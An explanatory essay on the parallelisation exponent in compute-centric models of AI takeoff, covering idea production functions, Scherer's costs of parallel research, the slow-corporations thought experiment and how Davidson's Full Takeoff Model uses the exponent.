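# Parallelisation penalties in compute-centric models of AI takeoff

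## How takeoff models describe AI research

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a useful share of human work to being able to do practically all of it. To estimate its length, forecasters have to decide how AI research changes once AI systems do it, since developers could then run far more AI systems as researchers than they could ever hire people. Economists have long argued that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. Many takeoff models include the same effect for AI systems doing research, called a parallelisation penalty.

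In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He reasons that a single success such as automated driving might carry AI past 5%, and that by 50% AI may already have transformed the economy.

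### Effective compute

Developers make AI better in two ways, by using more training compute and by writing better software. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run that produces the system. Developers can increase it by spending more on chips or by buying chips that perform more operations per dollar. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use "software" broadly to include network architectures, training methods, data, and the programs that developers build around a finished model.

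Researchers call better software of this sort algorithmic progress, and they usually measure it by how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach the same level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. The estimates the paper collects for language models in general range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for the initial training of small models, to a factor of 10 a year, for the whole development process.

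Effective compute combines both sources of progress by multiplying the software level by the physical compute. If 2025 algorithms can do with one operation what 2020 algorithms did with ten, each operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020. A laboratory that doubles its software level and triples its physical compute in a year increases its effective compute sixfold.

A takeoff model is compute-centric when it uses effective compute as a proxy for AI ability. Davidson assumes that, with 2020 methods, some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and that later research only reduces that amount. He treats takeoff as closing a gap in effective compute, which he guesses is a factor of 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. If effective compute roughly triples each year, which is about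 what he expects from human effort alone, closing the gap would take about eight years. He uses a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate how much AI's own contribution changes that figure.

The assumption is convenient because it lets a modeller write an equation in which better methods and more chips are interchangeable at a known rate. The drawback is that Davidson leaves out training data as a separate input, the delay between building a system and using it, and the chance that somebody discovers a new kind of AI to which the old compute figures hardly apply.

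### The idea production function

To find the speed of the crossing, a modeller needs a rule that turns research effort into better software. Takeoff modellers borrow one from the economics of growth, the idea production function. In words: software improves faster, in percentage terms, when more researchers work on it, and more slowly when it is already good, because the easier improvements have gone. In symbols:

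(dA/dt)/A = θ·L^λ·A^(−β)

- A is the software level: how much AI capability or output a fixed stock of chips yields with current algorithms.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, so the whole left-hand side is a growth rate. A value of 0.1 per year means 10% a year.
- L is the number of researchers at work at that moment.
- θ (theta) is a constant for the general productivity of research.
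- λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent. At 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate; below 1, it does less.
- β (beta) is the difficulty exponent. The larger it is, the more sharply growth slows as software gets better.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe λ as the returns to research effort at a given instant, while β covers what happens to those returns over time. A small example keeps them apart. Suppose that 100 researchers improve a laboratory's software by 10% a year, that λ is 0.5 and that β is 1. (These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not estimates.)

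Suppose the laboratory hires 300 more people, quadrupling its workforce. Because 4^0.5 is 2, the rate of software improvement only doubles, to 20% a year, rather than quadrupling to 40%. This shortfall appears immediately, before the software has improved. Suppose instead that the laboratory keeps its 100 researchers until they have doubled the software level. A^(−β) has then halved, and the same researchers improve the software by only 5% a year.

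The laboratory could undo the loss from crowding at once by removing the 300 newcomers. The loss from difficulty is permanent because the easy improvements are gone, so the laboratory can only make up for it with more research effort. To get back to 10% a year, it needs to double L^0.5, which takes 400 people, whereas 200 would be enough if λ were 1.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same equation to technology across the whole economy, with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. With these values, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate of technology by about 68%, and doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate by about 80%. These values may not hold for AI software.

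### Where the equation came from

The equation came out of a disagreement among economists about what sustains growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, and if the number keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (1995) argued that data from industrialised economies contradict this prediction, and he proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits them better.

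In Jones's version β is above 0, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires a workforce that keeps expanding, because L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The long-run growth rate depends on how fast the population grows, because population limits the supply of researchers. Later evidence supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 work by Bloom and others to support the claim that steady progress takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

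Past discoveries can make today's researchers more productive, an effect that Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls "standing on shoulders". They can also make new ideas harder to find, which Jones compares to a fishing pond where every catch makes the next fish harder to find. He combines the two effects in a single exponent, φ (phi). The amount of new knowledge that researchers produce is proportional to A^φ. Dividing by A to get a growth rate shows that β equals 1 − φ.

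That conversion matters because growth can slow even when standing on shoulders is the stronger force. If φ is 0.5, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas once the stock of knowledge has quadrupled. But those ideas add to a stock four times as large, so with the same number of researchers, the growth rate has halved. β can therefore be positive even while each researcher produces more new ideas every year.

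The parallelisation penalty comes from the "stepping on toes" effect. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use this phrase for the duplication that arises when more research is done at the same time. Duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when firms knowingly race their rivals to develop a more powerful computer chip. In both cases, the average researcher contributes less as the number of researchers grows, so λ in the equation is below 1.

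### The software feedback loop

In Jones's economy the supply of researchers depends on how many people there are. An AI researcher is a program running on chips, and the number that a given stock of chips can support depends on how good the software is. So L comes to depend on A, which closes a loop:

1. AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do the work of AI research.
2. Their research raises the software level.
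3. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. The enlarged workforce pushes research forward again, less what its members lose by working at the same time (λ) and what the remaining problems have gained in difficulty (β).

The workforce of AI copies could be very large, because training a leading AI system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train such a system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, with many millions likely within a few years. However, the number of copies may overstate how much work early systems can do. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought expects efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed after the first such systems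 arrive.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a saving in the cost of training a system, as in the GPT-2 example, but step 3 of the loop depends on the cost of running one. Forethought judges that training and running efficiency both double about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training language models and under four months for running them. The second estimate includes some savings that don't come from software. Software progress also gives AI systems new capabilities, which Forethought considers more important than efficiency. To include these gains in the same variable, it counts an improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

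Models differ in how much they include beyond the software feedback loop. Forethought holds hardware constant to see how far software progress alone could go, since it doesn't have to wait for new chips to be built. Davidson and Houlden build on that analysis in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Davidson's 2023 model also includes hardware research, rising spending and the period when AI can do only part of the research.

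### Foom and fizzle

The loop need not slow down when β is positive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements require more work, provided that the capacity for work grows by enough to compensate.

A loop in which the growth rate of software keeps rising is informally called "foom", and one in which it falls is called "fizzle". Cunningham and colleagues call the rising case self-sustaining acceleration, and specify that it must happen without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. A constant growth rate lies between foom and fizzle and requires an exact balance of forces.

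Forethought uses a toy example to show how the feedback loop can fizzle out or accelerate. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and the loop fizzles out. If the requirement instead grows from two papers to three and then to four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, the number of researchers would become infinite at eight months, though physical limits would intervene before then.

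In the example, each researcher produces one paper a month no matter how many others are working, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.5, two researchers would together produce only about 1.4 papers a month. The three-paper doubling would then take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, longer than the previous doubling, so the loop would slow down instead of speeding up. But if the second doubling had required only 2.4 papers, it would have taken 1.7 months with the same λ, and the loop would still have sped up. The outcome therefore depends on λ relative to β.

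A loop that fizzles can still make a great deal of progress if it starts fast. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By then software has improved about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025 from software, hardware and spending together.

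## How the exponent turns more researchers into faster research

The idea production function includes the number of researchers as L^λ, so a laboratory that multiplies its workforce by N and changes nothing else speeds up its research by a factor of N^λ. The original workforce would have to work N^λ times faster to match that pace, so N^λ is the effective labour speed of the enlarged workforce.

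Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 5,000, a 50-fold increase. With λ at 0.4, its effective labour speed is 50^0.4, or about 4.8, so the 5,000 researchers need roughly eleven weeks to make the progress that the original 100 would make in a year. With λ at 0.7 they need a little over three weeks, and with λ at 1 they need about one. The table gives the effective labour speed for three sizes of increase.

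| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50 times | 3.2 | 4.8 | 15 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |

The choice of exponent, λ, makes little difference when a laboratory doubles its staff. With a thousandfold increase, which AI copies might bring, research is 16 times faster if λ is 0.7 than if it is 0.3. To go ten times faster, a laboratory needs 27 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7, about 320 times as many if it is 0.4, and more than 2,000 times as many if it is 0.3.

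When λ is below 1, an additional researcher adds less than the average researcher does. If a workforce grows 50-fold and λ is 0.4, the average member contributes just under a tenth of what a member of the original team did. An additional researcher adds λ times that average, or about 4% of an original member's contribution.

Using a single exponent also assumes that only the ratio of increase matters, so going from 2 researchers to 100 has the same proportional effect as going from 4,000 to 200,000. This assumption makes modelling easier, but it is not obviously true of laboratories.

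Some models apply the penalty to labour and compute together. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines researchers and the chips they use for experiments into one quantity, effective research effort, and raises it to the power λ. If a laboratory in such a model adds researchers without adding chips, research effort rises proportionally less than the number of researchers, and the exponent then reduces the gain further.

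### Where the loss comes from

A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research has no such guarantee. A second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing, because everyone could already use the first.

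A small experiment with AI researchers produced duplication of this kind. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory, which wrote 40 papers in sequence for $92, with three working in parallel, which wrote 40 each for about $280 in total. The three reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but some of their work was redundant, and they achieved less per unit of computing than the single laboratory. The total cost tripled mostly because the three laboratories did three times as much work. Three laboratories are also far too few to show what would happen with thousands.

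Copies of one AI system may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work, since they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but expects that developers will eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

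Even researchers who never repeat each other's work have to combine their results. Suppose ten teams each find a change that improves how a model learns. Before the laboratory can use all ten in one training run, somebody has to check whether they interfere with one another. Ten changes make 45 pairs to check, and a hundred make 4,950.

Software engineers know this problem from Brooks's law, which states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote this in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. The law's entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explains that the benefit of dividing work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of communicating and merging the results grows in proportion to N².

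Taken literally, that arithmetic implies that beyond a certain size, every new recruit slows the project down. N^λ can't reproduce this, because with any λ above 0 a larger workforce is always faster. But Brooks was writing about projects already behind schedule. Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes his conclusion that adding people to a late three-person team gives a worse product, later, than keeping the three and moving the deadline. Part of the reason is what he called "ramp up" time, during which newcomers learn what the project has already done. According to the reference article *Brooks's law*, he considered the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

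A laboratory that stays large for years goes through the ramp-up only once, and AI copies might need hardly any. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same trained network and working context as its colleagues, and read their code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. The 4,950 pairs of changes would still need checking.

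Some steps can't begin until others have finished. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. However many engineers there are, productivity won't double within ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several such rounds. AI research has the same constraint. During training, a model's network changes in small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it can't shorten each experiment indefinitely.

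*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the extreme case, in which additional researchers have almost nothing useful to do until the next experiment in the sequence finishes. It also suggests some uses for them in the meantime, such as going back over existing data. A later section discusses whether this kind of waiting imposes a hard ceiling rather than just a low exponent.

The last cause is that an employer hiring very many people has to accept weaker ones. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers. It has an experienced core of about 300 and perhaps a fifth of the thousand best people in the world. Most of the others are more like typical technology workers, whom the company attracted with high salaries over a few years. If it doubled its staff again, the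 new half would presumably be weaker on average.

Whether this loss belongs in λ depends on how the modeller counts researchers. Suppose a laboratory triples its headcount, but the recruits are weaker, so it gains only as much as it would from doubling a workforce of constant quality. If λ is 0.7 for workers of constant quality, research becomes 2^0.7, or 1.6, times faster. A modeller who looked only at headcount would see that tripling it made research 1.6 times faster, and would infer a λ of 0.44.

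The distinction matters for AI because the 200,000th copy of a system is exactly as able as the first. An exponent estimated from human headcounts is therefore too pessimistic for AI copies to the extent that it includes the falling quality of recruits. It may be too optimistic in another respect, because human recruits bring different ideas and copies of the same system may not.

### The price of trying everything at once

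Even a laboratory whose researchers are equally good, never repeat each other and need no meetings would waste effort by trying all its ideas at once. If it tried them one at a time, it could stop after a success and skip the remaining attempts. Scherer (1966) calculated the size of this waste in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*.

Scherer considers a project that could succeed by many different routes, none certain to work. He mentions Thomas Edison, who is said to have tried 1,600 materials before he found a suitable filament for his light bulb. Edison's carbon filament later turned out not to be the only one that worked. In the simplest version of the model, every approach has the same chance p of success, costs the same amount M and takes one period. The approaches succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough.

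If each approach fails with probability q = 1 − p, the chance that at least one of N approaches succeeds is 1 − q^N. Ten approaches with a 20% chance each give an 89% chance of at least one success. A laboratory with ten teams can try all ten at once and know the outcome after one period, at a cost of 10M. A laboratory with one team tries them in turn and stops at the first success, which on average takes about 4.5 periods and costs about 4.5M.

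So ten times as many teams finish 4.5 times sooner, at a little over twice the cost. This corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.65, because 10^0.65 is roughly 4.5. The speedup is less than tenfold because no team can use a result that doesn't exist yet. The teams don't duplicate work in the ordinary sense, since all ten are trying different things.

For the general case, Scherer spreads the N approaches evenly over T periods, so that N/T of them run in each. The expected cost is

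E(C) = (NM/T) · [1 + q^(N/T) + q^(2N/T) + … + q^((T−1)N/T)]

The factor in front is the cost of one period's work. Each term in the brackets is the chance that the project reaches the corresponding period because everything tried earlier has failed. Spreading the project over more periods always lowers the expected cost, but by less each time, so each further reduction in time costs more than the last.

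The extra cost of running approaches in parallel depends on how sure of success the project has to be. If the laboratory plans enough approaches for a 99% chance, Scherer finds that running them all in one period costs about 4.3 times as much as spreading them over 25. Having 25 times as many teams therefore makes the project only 25/4.3, or about 5.8, times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.55. If the laboratory settles for a 50% chance, the cost ratio is only 1.4, the project is about 18 times as fast, and λ is 0.9. The penalty is smaller at 50% because the laboratory would have had to try most of the approaches anyway, whereas at 99% an early success would usually have made most of them unnecessary.

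These exponents are converted from Scherer's cost figures, and they apply to a stylised project rather than to a field of research. But they suggest that λ is not a fixed property of researchers, because the same teams, working in the same way, lose much more from working in parallel on one project than on another.

Clever scheduling recovers little of the loss. Scherer computed the cheapest timetable for trying 60 approaches, each with a 5% chance of success, over six periods. It starts with 6 approaches and rises to 17 in the last period, because an early success would make the later ones unnecessary. It costs only 3.3% less than running ten in every period.

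Scherer then makes the model more realistic, and most of his changes strengthen the case for going slowly. If some approaches are more promising than others, a laboratory working in sequence tries the best ones first, so it loses less time by not trying them all at once. If researchers learn from each attempt, only those who wait for earlier results can use what was learned. He adds that parallel teams within one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, and cites the US Air Force's early concentration on one way of protecting re-entering missiles from heat.

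Some of Scherer's considerations favour working in parallel. Teams may inspire one another, share expensive equipment or try harder because they are competing. He doubts that these effects are strong enough to reverse the general pattern, though he admits there was little evidence either way. Parallel work also tends to produce several successes, which is useful if the laboratory wants the best solution rather than an adequate one.

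Working in parallel can still be worthwhile. Scherer advises comparing the extra cost with the benefits of finishing earlier, and running more approaches at once when those benefits are large. An AI developer with close rivals and cheap copies of its AI systems might reasonably accept an enormous amount of waste.

### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

A researcher who works twice as fast avoids most of these losses. She doesn't duplicate her own work or need an extra meeting with herself, and she knows how one idea turned out before she starts on the next. Modellers can therefore give speed its full value and apply the exponent only to numbers:

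effective labour speed = s·N^λ

Here s is the serial speed, or how fast one researcher completes steps that must be done in sequence, relative to an original human researcher. N is the number of researchers relative to the original workforce.

The difference matters for AI because a developer has some choice about how to use its chips. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future system, as good as the best human researchers, that runs at human speed on a fifth of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. About ten H100s could run either one copy at 50 times human speed or 50 copies at human speed.

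Relative to one human-speed copy, fifty such copies have an effective labour speed of 15 if λ is 0.7 and 4.8 if λ is 0.4. A single copy running 50 times as fast has an effective labour speed of 50 in both cases. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer speed over more copies unless λ is 1.

In practice, AI systems usually use chips more efficiently when they run slowly, so ten H100s would support more than the 50 slow copies assumed in that comparison. To match the fast copy, they would have to support about 270 slow copies if λ is 0.7, and nearly 18,000 if λ is 0.4. A moderate efficiency gain might therefore make slow copies the better choice under a mild penalty, but would be very unlikely to do so under a harsh one.

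Two million H100s could run 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed or ten million at human speed. Compared with 4,000 human researchers, and with λ at 0.7, the first arrangement has an effective labour speed of about 770 and the second about 240. The first is therefore about three times as fast, although both could be described as "ten million researchers' worth of AI".

Greenblatt and Lifland's serial speed factor of 50 covers more than how fast AI systems think. It includes a factor of about 3 because they can work around the clock, and some allowance for their being better at sharing what they know and at passing easier tasks to weaker, faster models.

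But the formula measures only labour. If an experiment needs a week on the chips, a researcher who thinks 50 times faster waits the equivalent of nearly a year for the result. She can use that time to plan the next experiment more carefully, but she can't make this one finish sooner. So s·N^λ gives the pace of researchers' own work, and research as a whole may be much slower.

The formula has no separate term for researchers' ability. A better researcher may choose more informative experiments, a skill that forecasters call research taste, and so learn more from the same chips. She may also solve a problem that no number of weaker colleagues could. To include these effects, a modeller has to decide how much extra speed, or how many extra researchers, a given improvement in ability is worth.

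The modeller also has to decide whether better software means more AI researchers or faster ones. If doubling the software level doubles the number of copies, effective labour speed rises by a factor of 2^λ, but if it doubles their speed instead, effective labour speed doubles, whatever λ is. Two models with the same exponent can therefore produce different feedback loops.

### The slow corporations

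Most people have no intuition for how much research 200,000 superhumanly fast AI systems would do. To make the question easier, Greenblatt and Lifland ask instead how badly a company would do if its researchers were much slower and fewer than they are today. They compare three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
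| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a plausible AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are one calendar year as experienced by AI systems working at 50 times human speed. SlowCorp's staff, in effect, work at a fiftieth of normal speed. The number of chips falls from column to column so that each company has the same total amount of computing.

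Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, expects SlowCorp to get much less done. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output, so going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. He argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much, and his best guess is a factor of 20.

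Both steps involve the same fiftyfold change in working time, but the workforce grows 5-fold in the first and 50-fold in the second. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for a penalty that gets harsher as companies grow. This is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The extra staff then contribute about the same to both steps, because 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2.

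Neither exponent was measured. Greenblatt and Lifland rightly describe their allowance for the parallelisation penalty as fairly aggressive. Had they kept 0.7 throughout, the 50-fold increase in staff would have multiplied labour speed by 15 rather than 3.2. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a generous view of how well a huge workforce cooperates.

Ignoring differences in quality, each step multiplies effective labour speed, s·N^λ, by around 150 to 160. But Greenblatt expects algorithms to improve only 10 or 20 times faster, so something besides labour must be holding progress back. The obvious candidate is compute, which is the same for all three companies. AutomatedCorp can put far more thought into each experiment, but it has no more chips to run experiments on.

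The thought experiment tests whether people's intuitions are consistent. Many people feel that slowing researchers down 50-fold would cripple a company but that speeding them up 50-fold wouldn't help much. Greenblatt and Lifland ask why today's speed would be special. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To those aliens, a company like NormalCorp would be as astonishing as the automated company is to us, and they might be just as sceptical about how much it could add.

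The argument works in both directions, as its authors acknowledge. Someone who believes that SlowCorp would nearly keep up with NormalCorp should also expect automation to speed up research only a little.

There are reasons why the two steps might not match, and Greenblatt and Lifland go through several:

- A week may be an unnaturally short time for human work, since people lose hours getting started and switching between tasks. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks instead.
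- A few outstanding researchers may matter more than the general standard. SlowCorp loses its outstanding people, whereas AutomatedCorp gains outstanding people when the company already had some.
- Companies may already have balanced their spending between staff and chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because AI research has continued to advance while its computing grew by a factor of more than ten million in twelve years.

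They also assume that AutomatedCorp's researchers have enough variety in their ideas that the similarity of AI copies makes no big difference. This assumption removes one of the main reasons to expect a harsh penalty.

### What readers objected to

Several replies to the essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* on a discussion forum were about parallel work. One commenter suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over instead of finding many more. They also expected the work of managing the groups and combining their results to grow faster than the number of groups, and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one.

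The response was that AutomatedCorp gains more from its workers' speed than from their number. With an exponent of 0.4, which the respondent chose as about the harshest value they had heard of, having 50 times as many workers increases labour speed only 5-fold, while the workers' own speed increases it 50-fold. Even if the additional copies contributed nothing, AutomatedCorp would still have 4,000 first-rate researchers working 50 times faster than people.

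This is a good answer to the worry about duplicated insights, but it shows how much the argument depends on s rather than N^λ. Another commenter questioned s, saying that automation would give a company more people who can think for longer between experiments. They suspected that the gains from longer thinking diminish quickly, because researchers develop their judgement mostly by seeing how experiments turn out, and AutomatedCorp can't run more experiments than NormalCorp. If that is right, a 50-fold increase in speed should count for less than a factor of 50, and s should have its own penalty.

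A commenter also suggested that, instead of trading intuitions, people draw the research as a tree of steps, some of which must come before others. Suppose a project has 100 steps of one day each. If they form a single chain, a hundred researchers take 100 days, as long as one researcher would. If they form ten separate chains of ten steps, ten researchers finish in 10 days. The commenter thought that much of the disagreement came from people picturing different trees without saying so, some deep and narrow, others wide with plenty of ways around any slow step.

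When the tree is deep and narrow, adding more researchers helps little. Faster researchers can still help, because they get through a chain of 100 steps more quickly as long as the steps consist of their own work. If the steps are long experiments, faster researchers don't help much. The reply to the suggestion expressed doubt that toy trees would add much to the evidence from how far AI companies already divide up their research and from what economists have found in other fields. But it acknowledged that AI systems might coordinate notably better than people, and that a toy model could help there.

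The most damaging objection, which has little to do with λ, is that a company suddenly given SlowCorp's resources would struggle partly because AI companies have built their methods around the present balance of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and one commenter asked what anyone would do with them. Ordinary training runs, for instance, take longer than the one week SlowCorp has. If the whole field had developed with so few researchers and so many chips, it would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day.

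Some of SlowCorp's troubles thus come from the shock of a sudden change, and AutomatedCorp gains nothing from avoiding that shock. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had always lived under its constraints, and the commenter said they had no idea what such a company would achieve. That weakens the estimate of at least tenfold for the first step, which is the thought experiment's only support for the second. The question about the aliens still stands, because it is about why today's speed should be special and doesn't depend on any particular guess about SlowCorp.

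## How the Full Takeoff Model uses the exponent

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses the exponent in a simulation of the whole economy. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, introduces the accompanying website, which has a "playground" where visitors can adjust the model's settings and see how the forecast changes. One setting is the parallelisation exponent, λ, which is 0.7 by default.

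The model forecasts how long takeoff lasts, from when 20% of cognitive tasks are automatable to when 100% are. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a share of tasks as automatable when developers have trained AI that can readily do those tasks and there are enough chips to run it in place of everyone who does them now. If AI could do half of all cognitive tasks but the world's chips could run only one copy, those tasks would not count as automatable.

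### The loop and its headline result

Davidson starts with a simple calculation in which AI contributes nothing to its own development. In his example, spending on training runs grows by 30% a year, the computing that a dollar buys by 40%, and software by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so effective compute grows at their sum, 110% a year, and closing a millionfold gap takes about 13 years.

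In the full model, these growth rates depend on what AI can already do:

1. Developers use more effective compute in their largest training runs, and the resulting AI can do more tasks.
2. AI takes over those tasks, and the people who used to do them move at once to tasks that AI can't do yet.
3. The economy produces more, and research into chips and software speeds up. Once AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors notice its potential and spending rises faster.
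4. Better chips, better software and more money increase effective compute again.

Discussing the model's weaknesses, Davidson says that the main effect of AI automation is to speed up hardware and software progress. The exponent acts directly on that effect. He also admits that the model assumes how investment will grow, rather than working out how much firms would want to invest given their expected profits.

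With Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them in 2040. Many of the settings are highly uncertain, so Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with sampled settings. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median date for full automation in these runs is 2045, and the median takeoff lasts 3.6 years among runs that reach full automation before 2100.

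A takeoff of three or four years is fast, even though nothing in the model happens suddenly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### One step of research

At each time step, the simulation calculates how much research the world does on chips and on software, and how much both improve as a result. The calculation has the same form for each, so describing the software case is enough.

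The first stage combines human labour, AI labour and equipment into a single quantity, research input. The model does this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard economic formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. This prevents unlimited progress on one task from making up for slow progress on another. In the part of the model that covers ordinary goods and services, for example, even infinite cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical equipment and technology stay the same.

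Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, writing code and designing experiments, with half the staff on each. AI takes over the coding and does ten times as much of it. The former coders move to designing experiments, doubling the staff there. A simple average would put research input at six times its old level. A CES function with an elasticity of one half (a value chosen for this example) puts it at 3.3 times, and even unlimited coding would raise it only to four times.

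The second stage raises research input to the power λ and adds the result to a running total of all past research. The third turns the growth of that total into better software. In symbols:

Q_new = Q_old + c·R^λ

A_new / A_old = (Q_new / Q_old)^k

- R is the research input in this step.
- Q is the cumulative total, and c is a constant that sets its units.
- A is the software level, as before.
- k is the return on cumulative input, or how many times software doubles when Q doubles. Davidson's default for software is 1.25.

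Suppose the total is 100 and an ordinary year of research adds 10. The total grows by 10%, and software improves by about 13%. If AI raises research input to 3.3 times its ordinary level, the year's progress depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Added to the total | Improvement in software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 23 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 14% |

At 0.1, more than tripling the research input makes almost no difference.

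Further progress also gets harder as the running total grows. If λ is 0.7 and research input stays at its new level, the following year again adds 23, but to a total of 123 instead of 100. Software improves by 24% that year, down from 30%.

The model penalises parallel work because it applies the exponent to each step's input before adding it to the total. For example, 100 researchers working for ten years contribute 10 × 100^0.7, or about 250 units, while 1,000 researchers working for one year contribute 1,000^0.7, or about 126. Both groups put in 1,000 years of work, but the work counts for about half as much when it is all done in one year. If the model applied the exponent to the total instead, it would treat the two groups alike, and there would be no penalty for working in parallel.

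### Fixed chips and full automation

The full model has too many moving parts for anyone to see from the exponent alone whether research speeds up or slows down. A stripped-down version makes this easier. Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips never changes, and doubling the software level doubles the number of AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to A. Leaving out constants, the model reduces to two statements:

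- The total grows by A^λ per unit of time.
- A equals Q^k.

Substituting the second equation into the first shows that Q grows by Q^(λk) per unit of time. Dividing by Q gives its growth rate, Q^(λk − 1). If λk is more than 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and the growth rate of software rises with it. If λk is less than 1, both rates fall.

With Davidson's defaults, the product is 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, so the loop gradually slows down. Each doubling of software reduces its growth rate by about 7%, so the rate halves only after software has improved a thousandfold. Without the penalty, the product would be 1.25. Each doubling would then raise the growth rate by about 15%, and the rate would double once software was 32 times better.

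In this simple version, the parallelisation penalty determines whether AI progress keeps accelerating or fizzles out. This holds only if Davidson's estimate of 1.25 excludes the losses from parallel work, which depends on how he made the estimate.

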